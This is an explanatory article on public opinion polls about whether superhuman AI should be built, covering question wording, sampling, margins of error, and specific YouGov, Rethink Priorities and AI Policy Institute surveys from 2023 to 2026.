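# Opinion polls on whether superhuman AI should be built

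## What the polls ask and how to read their percentages

Since 2023, pollsters in the United States and Britain have asked the public whether companies should build AI that is smarter than humans, delay it, or never build it. The questionnaires use the terms "superintelligence" and "smarter-than-human AI", which both refer to superhuman AI, meaning AI that clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. In most of the polls, more people favour stopping or delaying than going ahead. The margin varies widely, and much of the variation comes from the questions, which differ more than the headlines suggest.

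### Why pollsters began to ask

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Two months later, 60% of Americans polled by Monmouth University said they had heard of it or something like it, according to *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. It gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The letter posed four "should we" questions, including whether to develop nonhuman minds that might one day outsmart and replace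 people, and argued that unelected technology leaders must not decide such things. Pollsters now had a concrete proposal to ask people about. The proposal was narrower than many remember, since the letter explicitly does not seek a pause on AI development in general.

Leading companies say they are trying to build superhuman AI, so the question about it is not hypothetical either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was beginning to aim for superintelligence, and Meta added the word to the name of its AI division later that year. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute responded with a second statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support.

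Polls on superhuman AI are a small part of the polling on AI. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, an overview from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviewed the survey literature and drew on a database of 189 public opinion surveys from 2014 to 2023. They found mixed feelings about AI, leaning somewhat towards concern, general support for regulation, and low to middling trust in either companies or governments to manage the technology well. They also found that researchers mostly write their own questions, seldom test whether those questions measure what they should, and seldom repeat them. Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running American tracker. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) begins to fill that gap, reporting results for the same core questions from two waves of an American survey, in February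 and March 2026 and in June and July 2026.

### Five kinds of question

Journalists and campaigners report at least five kinds of question as "the public wants to stop AI".

| The question, in its plainest form | What a yes amounts to |
|---|---|
| Is AI moving too fast? | A judgement about pace, with no policy attached |
| Should development slow down? | A wish for less speed, with no rule and no date |
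| Should there be a pause? | A halt that ends, after a fixed time or once some condition holds |
| Should developers wait until the AI is proven safe? | No building now, but building later if the proof arrives |
| Should governments ban it? | No building, with no stated end |

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People could answer that question without saying what should happen next.

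The British firm Public First asked the same 2,052 Americans questions of both the second and the fifth kind in March 2023. On pace, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted it to continue at about the same speed and 11% wanted to accelerate it. According to AI Impacts' list, 24% thought "banning new research into AI" was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one. For the fourth kind, Dreksler and colleagues cite an August 2023 survey in which 57% of Americans wanted work on AI to stop until there was a worldwide ethical framework for it. If the condition about the framework is left out, the result looks like majority support for stopping AI altogether.

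Ruth, an invented respondent, is a pharmacist. When a pollster asks whether AI is moving too fast, she says yes, because the software at work has changed three times in a year. She would like development to slow down so that regulators can catch up. She supports a six-month pause because six months seems little to lose. She also thinks developers should wait until superhuman AI is proven safe, since every drug she dispenses had to pass that test. But she says governments should not ban superhuman AI, because her father has Parkinson's disease and she hopes that a machine cleverer than any neurologist will find a treatment.

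Ruth's answers are consistent. Four polls would count her in the majority against AI companies, and a fifth would count her among the opponents of a ban. Her fourth answer is conditional. She would accept superhuman AI if it were proven safe, but the poll's percentage doesn't show that. Her neighbour, who thinks nobody should ever build it, agrees with her on the first three questions. He may well hesitate at the fourth, since saying yes would imply that proof of safety is enough. Only the question about a ban clearly separates them.

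Many people seem to support slowing or pausing AI development but not banning it. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reviewed about 28 surveys from that year and concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The polls also differ in what would be stopped. A ban on "new research into AI" would cover software for reading X-rays, but a ban on superhuman AI would not, so a respondent can consistently reject the first and favour the second.

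### Who answers, and who pays

The textbook way to poll a country is to draw a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pollsters rarely manage this fully, so they usually compromise by using a probability-based panel. The firm picks home addresses or telephone numbers at random, invites the people it reaches to join, and surveys them online from then on. The Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) points out that the firm knows the chance of picking each address but not the chance that the person living there will agree to take part.

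People sign themselves up for an opt-in panel, through advertisements or websites that offer rewards, and the firm draws its sample from whoever has joined. This is cheaper and faster than probability sampling, and it is the most common approach in AI surveys. Among the 112 surveys for which Dreksler and colleagues had sampling information, only 18% used probability samples, and 43% took online volunteers without quotas or any other adjustment.

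Opt-in pollsters who adjust their results rely largely on weighting, which probability pollsters also need. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 600 women and 400 men, but the population is half women and half men. Each woman's answer then counts as 0.83 of a response (50 divided by 60) and each man's as 1.25 (50 divided by 40). If 70% of the women and 50% of the men favour a ban, the raw figure is 62% and the weighted figure is 60%. Real polls weight by age, education, region and past vote at the same time. Weighting cannot correct for differences within these groups. If people who fill in surveys for rewards are more at ease with computers than others of their age and schooling, and think differently about AI as a result, the weighted figure will still contain that error.

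The Pew Research Center measured the size of such errors by comparing three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples with 28 benchmarks from government sources. The panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples did badly on some subjects, overestimating the share of adults on food stamps by 16 points, but did well on others, including the 2020 presidential vote. No official statistic exists for opinions about superhuman AI, so nobody can say whether opt-in samples measure them well or badly.

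Part of the problem with opt-in polls is that some people will answer anything to get the reward. For *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) surveyed 11,114 opt-in respondents and included questions designed to catch false answers. Of these respondents, 6% claimed to use Fizzypress, an invented social media platform, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Probability-based panels largely avoid this problem because people can join only by invitation.

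The sponsor of a poll is the organisation that pays for it and usually shapes its questions, while a separate firm may carry it out. YouGov, for instance, has asked about AI on its own account and also for the AI Policy Institute, which AI Impacts labels a pro-caution advocacy organisation. A sponsor with a cause does not make the sample worse, but it may choose wording that favours the answers it wants, or not publish results it dislikes. Readers can check the wording in the toplines, the published list of exact questions with the overall percentage for each answer, but they cannot check polls that were never published. Dreksler and colleagues give a British example of why toplines matter. In one survey, 43% thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. A reader who saw only the last two figures would learn that pessimists outnumbered optimists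 two to one, but not that the largest group was neither.

### The margin of error

Press reports usually attach a margin of error to a poll, most often about three points. It is the range within which chance in sampling alone would leave the result 95% of the time, and it comes from a short formula:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error for a random sample is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people in the sample. The square root is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure, and 95% of samples fall within 1.96 times that distance. If 60% of 1,000 people favour a ban, the square root is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 0.0155. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.030, a margin of about 3 points either way, so the range runs from 57% to 63%.

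The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. Subgroups are smaller and so have larger margins, about 6 points for 250 young adults within that poll. The difference between two separate polls of 1,000 people has a margin of about 4.3 points at these percentages, so a move from 60% to 63% may not reflect any change in opinion.

The formula assumes a simple random sample in which every answer counts equally. Weighting makes some answers count more than others, which reduces the information in the sample. Statisticians express this loss as a "design effect". A design effect of 1.5, which is fairly common, raises the 3-point margin of error to 3.7 points. In its *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), the American Association for Public Opinion Research asks pollsters who use probability samples to say whether they have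 adjusted the margin for the design effect.

Opt-in panels break the first assumption, and the profession has disagreed about how to report their precision. Langer (2026) quotes the association's verdict that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading". Yet guidance from AAPOR (2016) lists the simple formula among four common ways of expressing the precision of such samples. A margin printed under an opt-in poll is best read as the error the poll would have had if its respondents had been drawn at random.

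Election polls can be checked against official results, which show that sampling is not the only source of error. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 American polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified counts. About 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin of error, compared with the 5% expected from chance alone. He and Pew Research Center (2020) both suggest doubling the published margin as a rule of thumb. By that rule, 60% support for a ban is still a majority, but 54% may not be. The rule applies only roughly to issue polls, because election polls have their own difficulties, such as predicting who will vote. In one respect it understates the uncertainty in issue polls, because their questions can be worded in different ways, unlike the question on a ballot.

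### What the wording can do

Pollsters can test whether wording matters with a split-sample test, which gives random halves of the sample different versions of a question. Any gap larger than chance must come from the wording. The Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2002. When one half was asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, 52% chose domestic policy and 34% chose foreign policy. When "the war on terrorism" replaced "foreign policy" for the other half, 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war on terrorism. A poll's margin of error does not cover wording effects like this, which can also affect questions about AI.

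One cause is acquiescence, which Hill and Roberts describe in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* as a tendency to endorse any assertion whatever its content. An acquiescent respondent who agrees that governments should ban superhuman AI would also have agreed that companies should be free to build it. The error always inflates support for whichever statement the pollster printed. Bogus respondents add to this error, and 7% of Mercer's sample answered yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated yes/no questions. If 7% of a sample say yes to everything, a reported 60% for a ban means 57% among everyone else. The correction is modest, and a pollster can avoid most of the error by offering two opposed statements to choose between.

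Non-attitudes are harder to deal with. These are answers made up on the spot by people who had no view before they were asked. Dreksler and colleagues report that when the polling firm Ipsos asked Britons in 2022 about a politician who did not exist, 12% claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about him. Superhuman AI does not exist yet, and few people have had reason to form a view on it. Offering "don't know" as an answer would help, but only 11% of the questions in Dreksler and colleagues' database did so. A middle option also lets people avoid taking a side. In 2018 a survey asked Americans about developing machines that could outdo the average person at almost all economically useful tasks. By AI Impacts' figures, 31% were in favour and 27% against, which leaves 42% who took neither side. A poll that offers only "support" and "oppose" pushes such people to pick one, and a slight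 change of wording may decide which.

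## YouGov's questions on a six-month pause, April 2023

The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months. Within two weeks, on 3 April, YouGov put three questions to 20,810 American adults and published the answers the same day. It asked first how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people, then about a pause, and finally how concerned respondents were that AI would end the human race.

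YouGov (2023) first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a worldwide pause of at least six months on "certain large-scale AI systems", and that the signatories feared "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of those asked, 41% strongly supported it, 28% somewhat supported it, 9% somewhat opposed it, 4% strongly opposed it and 18% were not sure.

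In total, 69% were in favour and 13% were against. With 20,810 respondents, the margin of error from chance alone is about 0.6 points, so any serious doubt about the result has to be about the question or the panel.

### The test of three wordings

Respondents learned who wanted a pause and why, but not that anybody disagreed. Someone who had never thought about the matter could reasonably conclude that if a thousand experts were alarmed, a six-month pause was worthwhile. The 69% may therefore partly measure trust in technology leaders.

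YouGov took up the objection in a follow-up poll of 1,000 adult citizens, which it ran from 7 to 11 April on its opt-in panel. It ran a split-sample test with three wordings. The plain wording had no background at all. The original wording repeated the text of 3 April. The balanced wording added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits". YouGov reported these results:

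| Wording | Support | Oppose | Not sure (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Original | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Balanced | 60% | 20% | 20% |

AI Impacts lists the poll as 58% to 23%. The difference from the figures for the plain wording probably comes from adding shares that YouGov had already rounded.

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested". The caveat matters, and so does the size of the groups. A third of 1,000 is about 333 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups combines the uncertainty of both:

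margin for a difference = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For the plain and original wordings, p₁ is 0.57, p₂ is 0.61 and each group has 333 respondents, so the margin is about 7.5 points. Weighting widens the margin by a design effect, which is commonly approximated as 1 plus the square of the weights' standard deviation when the weights average 1, and the margin grows by the square root of that effect. In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a similar poll from that June, the standard deviation was 0.627, so the design effect was about 1.39. If the April weights were equally uneven, the margin for the difference was about 8.8 points.

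The observed difference was 4 points, so mentioning the letter and its signatories may have raised support by as much as 13 points or lowered it by as much as 5. An 18-point effect like the one in the Pew Research Center's test on the war on terrorism would almost certainly have shown up, but an effect of 4 or 5 points would usually have gone undetected. To detect a true 4-point difference four times out of five, YouGov would have needed roughly 2,400 people for each wording, even before allowing for weighting. Its 20,810 respondents on 3 April were more than enough. If YouGov had split them three ways, the margin for a difference would have been about 1.6 points.

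The lead of supporters over opponents is much more certain. Even with the plain wording it was 35 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points after weighting. So the one-sided background did not create the majority, though it may have enlarged it. The test varied only the background, and all three groups answered the same closing question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, so their answers don't show how support would change with a longer pause or a more specific target.

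### Why the same words drew 69% and then 61%

When asked the original wording, 69% of respondents supported a six-month pause on 3 April and 61% did about a week later. Opposition rose from 13% to 19%, and the share who were not sure hardly changed. The margin of error for the change in support is about 6 points after weighting, nearly all of it due to the later group's sample of 333 people, so chance could explain part of the 8-point fall but probably not all of it.

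The 3 April poll covered all American adults, while the follow-up covered only citizens. This can explain only a little of the difference between their results, because fewer than one American adult in ten is not a citizen. Even if every non-citizen had supported a pause, including them in the follow-up would have raised support only from 61% to about 65%.

Question order is a more likely explanation. On 3 April, people answered the pause question just after considering whether AI would overtake human intelligence. In the follow-up, YouGov dropped that earlier question and moved the pause question after the ones about extinction, because it worried that reading about "profound risks" had influenced people's answers about extinction. Respondents now reached the pause question after considering whether humanity might end within ten, 100, 1,000 or a million years, and after rating AI alongside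 eight other possible causes. That setting was far from neutral, even for the plain wording of the pause question.

This could have pushed people either way. Thinking about extinction might have made a pause more attractive. But AI came only fifth of the nine threats by level of concern, well behind nuclear weapons and world war, and people who had just rated those threats might have found a pause on AI less urgent.

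News may also explain the difference between the polls. YouGov noted that its 3 April poll came shortly after the letter, when the signatories' case was fresh, and critics had more time to reply before the follow-up. But concern about extinction stood at 46% in both polls, which suggests that the public was not becoming less afraid of AI in general and that the later sample was not just more relaxed about it. That leaves some mixture of chance, question order and a change of view about the letter in particular, which the two polls cannot separate.

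The results from two uses of the same wording differed by 8 points, more than the results from any two of the three wordings in the split-sample test. A difference of this size between two separate polls may well have a cause other than their wording.

### Rethink Priorities asks again

Rethink Priorities, an American think tank, paid for and ran its own version on 14 April. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) tested whether YouGov's results would hold with different wording and a different sample. They replaced "more than 1,000" technology leaders with "some", to put less pressure on respondents to agree, and added a short statement of the opposing view from "other technology leaders". These opponents had the same standing as the signatories, unlike the anonymous critics in YouGov's balanced wording.

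The respondents came from Prolific, an online pool of people who take part in studies for pay. They received £0.75 for about five minutes' work. The invitation called it only "a survey about current attitudes", so people with a special interest in AI had no particular reason to choose it. Of the 2,523 people who took part, 2,444 completed the survey and passed its attention checks.

Prolific's users do not resemble the American population, so Elsey and Moss corrected for this with multilevel regression and poststratification. They estimated how answers varied with traits such as age, sex, race, education, income, party and state, then predicted the answers for each combination of traits and weighted each prediction by that combination's share of the adult population. Like ordinary weighting, this method cannot correct for differences between Prolific users and other people with the same traits.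 Elsey and Moss checked one likely difference by weighting the sample for how often people used the internet, and the results hardly changed. Infrequent internet users tended to be more concerned about AI, so using an online sample probably did not exaggerate the concern.

An estimated 51% of American adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose it, with 20% neutral and 4% "don't know". Supporters outnumbered opponents about two to one, but 51% is too close to half to call a majority with any confidence, since even the simple formula gives a margin of error of 2 points for a sample of this size.

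YouGov offered no neutral option, which complicates the comparison with the Rethink Priorities survey, but the effect appears to have been modest. About 20% of respondents took no side under YouGov's balanced wording, compared with 24% who answered neutral or "don't know" in the Rethink Priorities survey. Most of the neutral group might therefore have told YouGov they were not sure.

Support was 9 points lower in the Rethink Priorities version than with YouGov's balanced wording, while the share taking no side was 4 points higher and opposition was 5 points higher, so neutral answers account for only part of the drop. Among people who took a side, support was 75% in YouGov's poll and 67% in Rethink Priorities' poll. Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral text explains the lower support. It may, but the panel and the statistical method also differed, and respondents were not randomly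 assigned to the two surveys.

Support exceeded opposition in every demographic group that Elsey and Moss examined, though men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause. Party made no clear difference to views on a pause, but when Elsey and Moss asked about a federal regulator for AI, Democrats favoured it more than others did. They suggest that people may have pictured a voluntary pause by developers. Neither their question nor YouGov's specified who would impose the pause, whereas the AI Policy Institute later asked about a legally enforced one.

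### Support without much worry

Elsey and Moss also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves or society. They estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. When asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, only 4% chose AI, the smallest share for any of the five named causes. The next smallest share, 8%, chose a pandemic, and 42% chose nuclear war.

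These figures differ from the 46% who told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and much of the difference comes from the form of the questions. YouGov's respondents rated each threat separately and could be concerned about all nine, as one in ten were, while Rethink Priorities' respondents could pick only one. In the discussion under an online version of the report, Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that AI might be many people's second choice, which a count of first choices would not show.

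YouGov also took its follow-up results as a sign that naming a possible cause of human extinction makes people more likely to express concern. Before mentioning any cause, it asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about specific causes, 46% were concerned about AI and 66% about nuclear weapons. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be concerned about its ending, so the general figure should be at least as high as the specific ones.

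Some of the support for a pause may reflect the same effect. Most people who favoured a pause in April 2023 probably hadn't wanted one before someone proposed it. Elsey and Moss called their own results preliminary and said more work was needed to tell real attitudes from "pseudo-opinions", another term for non-attitudes. Experience of AI seems to have led people to firmer views, both for and against a pause. Under all three wordings in YouGov's follow-up, people who often used AI tools were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause, but they were also more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure.

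### Repeats in June and August 2023

YouGov used the plain wording again from 1 to 5 June 2023, with 2,000 adult citizens. It found 30% strongly in support, 26% somewhat in support, 13% somewhat opposed, 7% strongly opposed and 23% not sure. In August it polled 1,000 adult citizens and reported 57% support, which it described as similar to the shares in April and June. Support for the plain wording went from 57% to 56% and back to 57% over about four months. If the news reduced support after 3 April, the drop ended within days.

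AI Impacts misreported the August figures in its summary of September 2023, which lists 58% as strongly supporting a pause and 22% as somewhat supporting it, for a total of 80% in favour. AI Impacts' longer list has the correct breakdown: 36% strongly and 22% somewhat in support, 11% somewhat and 8% strongly opposed, and about 23% unsure. The summary evidently lists the total for both kinds of support, 58%, as strong support alone. The error is easy to miss because the wrong figures add up to 99%, as rounded percentages might.

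YouGov seems to have last published an answer to this question in August 2023. The results it published from its AI surveys of March 2024, March 2025 and spring 2026 (*AI*, 2026) include no question about a pause, though each survey also contained dozens of questions that YouGov did not report. At least two-thirds of respondents in each survey wanted more regulation of AI, but more regulation could still allow development to continue.

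### What "some kinds of AI development" leaves open

The letter was about systems more powerful than GPT-4. The phrase "certain large-scale AI systems" in the original wording gave respondents at least a hint of this, but those who saw the plain wording had to decide which kinds of AI it meant. Many may have thought of deepfakes, the use of AI that most worried Americans in YouGov's August 2023 polling. Someone could truthfully say yes because they wanted to halt face-swapping software for six months, even if they had never heard of superhuman AI.

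The word "some" also makes agreement easy, because respondents need to favor pausing only one kind of AI. If they took the question literally, everyone who wanted a six-month pause on superhuman AI alone should also have agreed, so support for that narrower proposal in 2023 would be at most 57%.

The pattern by age suggests that superhuman AI was not people's main concern. In YouGov's April follow-up, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. If fear of such an AI were driving support for a pause, the youngest adults should have supported it most, but in June only 47% of them did, compared with 61% of the oldest group. Older people were more negative about AI in general, with 40% of those aged 65 and over saying its effects on society were negative, compared with 27% of those under 30. Elsey and Moss also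 found that the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause but the least inclined to believe that AI would surpass human intelligence. Fear of extinction still played some part. When Elsey and Moss compared people of similar age, education and party, those who thought AI was more likely to cause extinction were also more likely to support a pause.

A later poll by the American survey firm Verasight asked about AI closer to superhuman. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025, which asked about pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. Naming a more powerful kind of AI evidently did not deter people from supporting a pause. But Verasight also replaced the six months with a condition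 and credited the idea to "some experts" without mentioning any critics, so the 10-point rise in support over YouGov's plainly worded question cannot be attributed to the kind of AI alone.

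## The AI Policy Institute's polls of American voters, 2023 to 2026

After YouGov asked about a six-month pause on its own initiative, the AI Policy Institute sponsored the next polls on slowing or stopping AI. Daniel Colson, who had earlier co-founded a financial services company, founded the institute in 2023 to press for limits on AI. In its launch press release that August, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the institute wrote that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill that role. It also planned to use its polls to build relationships with politicians and "pressure lawmakers to take action".

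It is hard to both measure public opinion and shape it, but the institute also publishes topline results, some of which weaken its own case.

### Four questions about slowing down, July 2023

YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the institute from 18 to 21 July 2023, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Of these voters, 82% agreed that technology executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry" and 13% disagreed. The poll also included four questions about slowing or halting AI, for which AI Impacts lists these results:

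| What voters chose or supported | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| "We should go slowly and deliberately", rather than speed up | 82% | 8% |
| "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence", rather than quicken it | 72% | 12% |
| It would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% | 26% |
| "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% |

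Other accounts of the poll differ on how many people wanted to slow down. The institute's press release gave the split as 72% to 8%, while TIME later reported 82% to 8%. The release seems to have combined the 72% from one question with the 8% from another.

The same people answered all four questions, so changes in the news or differences between samples can't explain why support ranged from 82% down to 49%. At least a third of them wanted to go slowly but did not support a legally enforced pause. Most people would want any risky job done "slowly and deliberately", and choosing that answer doesn't commit them to a rule. Voters also read brief arguments before answering that question. AI Impacts lists no option to keep the current pace for either of the first two questions, although 39% of Americans had chosen that option when Public First offered it in March.

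The result for the pause is close to the 51% to 25% that Rethink Priorities had found in April.

### Preventing superintelligence, September 2023

From 2 to 6 September, YouGov surveyed another 1,118 voters for the institute, this time asking directly about superhuman AI. The margin of error was 3.2 points. According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent AI superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know.

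PC Gamer also quotes a description of the question as being about "whether regulation should have the goal of delaying super intelligence". Someone could want superintelligence delayed for 20 years, until researchers understand it better, without wanting it prevented. If voters had delay in mind, the 63% includes people who would accept superhuman AI eventually. The same ambiguity appears in TIME's summary of the institute's earlier polling, in which 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans wanted policy to prevent AI from "quickly" reaching superhuman capabilities.

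The other questions, several of which concerned dangers, may have influenced the answers, depending on their order, which the institute's press releases do not give. *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 65% would put keeping AI from bad actors ahead of giving everyone its benefits, while 22% preferred the ​reverse. Voters also preferred, by 46% to 22%, to focus on powerful unknown threats rather than on weaker known ones. In *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, 71% thought the risks called for caution and 29% feared that too much caution would deny people the benefits. A voter who had already answered those questions would have been thinking about AI mainly as a threat.

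Sigal Samuel's Vox article on the result, quoted in Mind Matters (2023), was titled *AI that's smarter than humans? Americans say a firm "no thank you."* Samuel argued that Americans had learned from social media to distrust technology executives, and that they were questioning whether the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI) outweighed its downsides. AGI usually means AI that can do most of what people can do, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. The word "firm" also overstates the result, because more than a third of voters disagreed or did not know. PC Gamer's headline went further, referring to legislation to stop such AI "from ever being achieved".

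### Why prevention was more popular than a pause

Permanent prevention is more restrictive than a temporary pause, yet it had 14 points more support. The margin of error for the difference between the two polls is about 4.6 points, so the gap is not plausibly due to chance.

Prevention is less restrictive in one respect, because it would stop only superintelligence. A pause on "advanced artificial intelligence research" could delay work on medicines or translation that people want now. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so preventing it takes nothing away from anyone today, and many people know the idea mainly from films in which it goes badly.

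Voters may also have been more willing to endorse a goal than a means of enforcing it. The July poll gives some evidence of this, because 62% thought it would be good if progress stopped or slowed significantly, but only 49% supported a legally enforced pause. Opposition was almost the same, at 26% and 25%, but about twice as many people took neither side on the legal pause. In September voters had only to say what regulation should aim for, with no mention of who would enforce it or how.

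The September question also asked voters whether they agreed with a statement, which probably added a few points because people tend to agree with statements they are given. The institute did not vary these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Neither poll asked voters to choose between a permanent and a temporary ban on superhuman AI, so the comparison doesn't show that Americans prefer a permanent one.

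### Slower, but not stopped

In May 2024 the institute again asked whether people agreed that it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly. The topline results, *AIPI Survey*, show that 50% of 1,053 respondents agreed, 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure. Agreement had fallen by 12 points in ten months, about twice the margin of error for the change. Opinion may have shifted, but the institute had also switched from YouGov to a sample drawn from other web panels and weighted the results differently.

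Later in the same questionnaire, respondents had to say whether AI progress should go faster or slower, with no other option, and 83% chose slower. This figure overstates support for a significant slowdown. Only 17% chose faster, so at least 16% of the sample chose slower after denying that a stop or a significant slowdown would be good. They may have wanted a slight slowdown or no change at all.

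The parties also differed more than the institute's headlines usually suggest. Among Republicans, 76% agreed with the statement about stopping or slowing, compared with 43% of Democrats and 35% of independents. But in a late June poll of 1,040 Americans that the institute shared with TIME, 75% of both Republicans and Democrats preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get "extremely powerful AI" first. The careful approach meant keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people in either party would oppose. An article on Todayville objected that "extremely powerful" was unclear.

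In the same poll, 50% thought the United States should use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, and 23% preferred to build one as fast as possible. This comes close to a question about whether to build superhuman AI, but the first option combined prevention with "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements", so people who wanted only the tests had to choose it too. Colson told TIME that, as he understood the polls, people did not regard a stop to AI development as a real possibility and overwhelmingly wanted development with guardrails.

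The institute tested this reading in January 2025, in a poll of 1,228 people. Respondents compared three policies, two at a time. A "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems larger than existing ones, until research had proved more powerful systems safe. "Safety mandates" would let companies build such systems but not release them until a government board had certified that they had dealt with extreme risks. Under "no regulation", only users would be held responsible for illegal uses.

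The institute offered the same three choices to 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, with some changes of wording. The figures come from *AIPI Toplines* for 2025 and *AI Toplines* (2026):

| Choice | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 48% to 18%, 34% not sure | 63% to 17%, 19% not sure |
| Ban or safety rules | 20% to 58%, 22% not sure | 21% to 66%, 13% not sure |
| Safety rules or no regulation | 73% to 7%, 20% not sure | 78% to 8%, 14% not sure |

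In January 2025, at least 28% of respondents chose the ban over no regulation but not over safety mandates. They evidently chose it because they did not want AI to go unregulated. The institute drew the same conclusion in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on the later poll, and called the support "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

The share of respondents who preferred a ban to no regulation rose by 15 points between the two polls, but the share who preferred a ban to safety rules barely changed. Part of the rise may come from the switch to likely voters, or from the new wording, in which the ban covered "more powerful" systems rather than "larger" ones.

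Neither poll measured support for a permanent ban on superhuman AI. The ban respondents could choose was a pause that would end with proof of safety, and it covered everything more advanced than today's systems, including many that would fall far short of superhuman. Someone could reject it as too broad and still want superhuman AI prohibited. Respondents who chose safety mandates also supported restricting companies, since a government board could indefinitely refuse to certify a superhuman system.

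### Do the questions lead the respondent?

Critics say the institute words its questions, especially the long ones, to favour caution. Other sponsors of AI polls face similar complaints. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), published by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, accused the firm Blue Rose Research of "leading questions and false choices" in a survey that tested messages for Democratic candidates.

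The institute's June 2026 poll contains a clearly leading question. Respondents read that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems as they become more powerful, and that Congress should ensure that somebody addresses it, and 84% agreed. The text presents a disputed claim as fact and joins it to a policy. Someone who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to deal with any risk there is can't answer accurately, and neither can someone who fears losing control of AI but doesn't trust Congress to help.

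The next question was whether companies should refrain from building systems smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". Of the respondents, 82% agreed, 8% disagreed and 10% were not sure. Disagreeing in effect meant saying that companies may build machines they can't control. Respondents had also just read that loss of control was a serious risk, and they had been given no reason to go ahead, such as medical progress or competition with China.

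A majority would probably still favour waiting until AI can be controlled if the question were better, but 82% is a poor guide to the size of that majority or to what people would accept in law. In the same poll, when the alternative was safety rules, only 21% preferred a legal ban on more powerful systems until research proved them safe. Both questions made building conditional on safety, but they differed in the kind of AI, in whether the law would enforce the condition, and in whether respondents had another way to express concern.

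The institute answers the charge by pointing to the range of wordings it has tried. Its 2026 report compares eight questions about federal oversight, some offering a choice between two approaches and others asking about a single proposal, and finds support between 59% and 78%. Support was lowest on a question about national-security testing that included arguments from both supporters and critics. These results are good evidence that most voters want some oversight. All eight questions concerned testing, standards or review, so they provide little evidence about voters' views on superhuman AI.

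The report also claims that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". The toplines don't support this for the three choices about a ban. The description of safety rules mentions preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, but not slower innovation, higher costs or any other objection.

### Opposite results on one California bill

In 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047, a California bill, both sponsored polls of Californians about it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take safety precautions and made them liable for catastrophic harm. The results show how much a poll sponsor's wording can change the answers, although the bill would not have stopped anyone from building superhuman AI.

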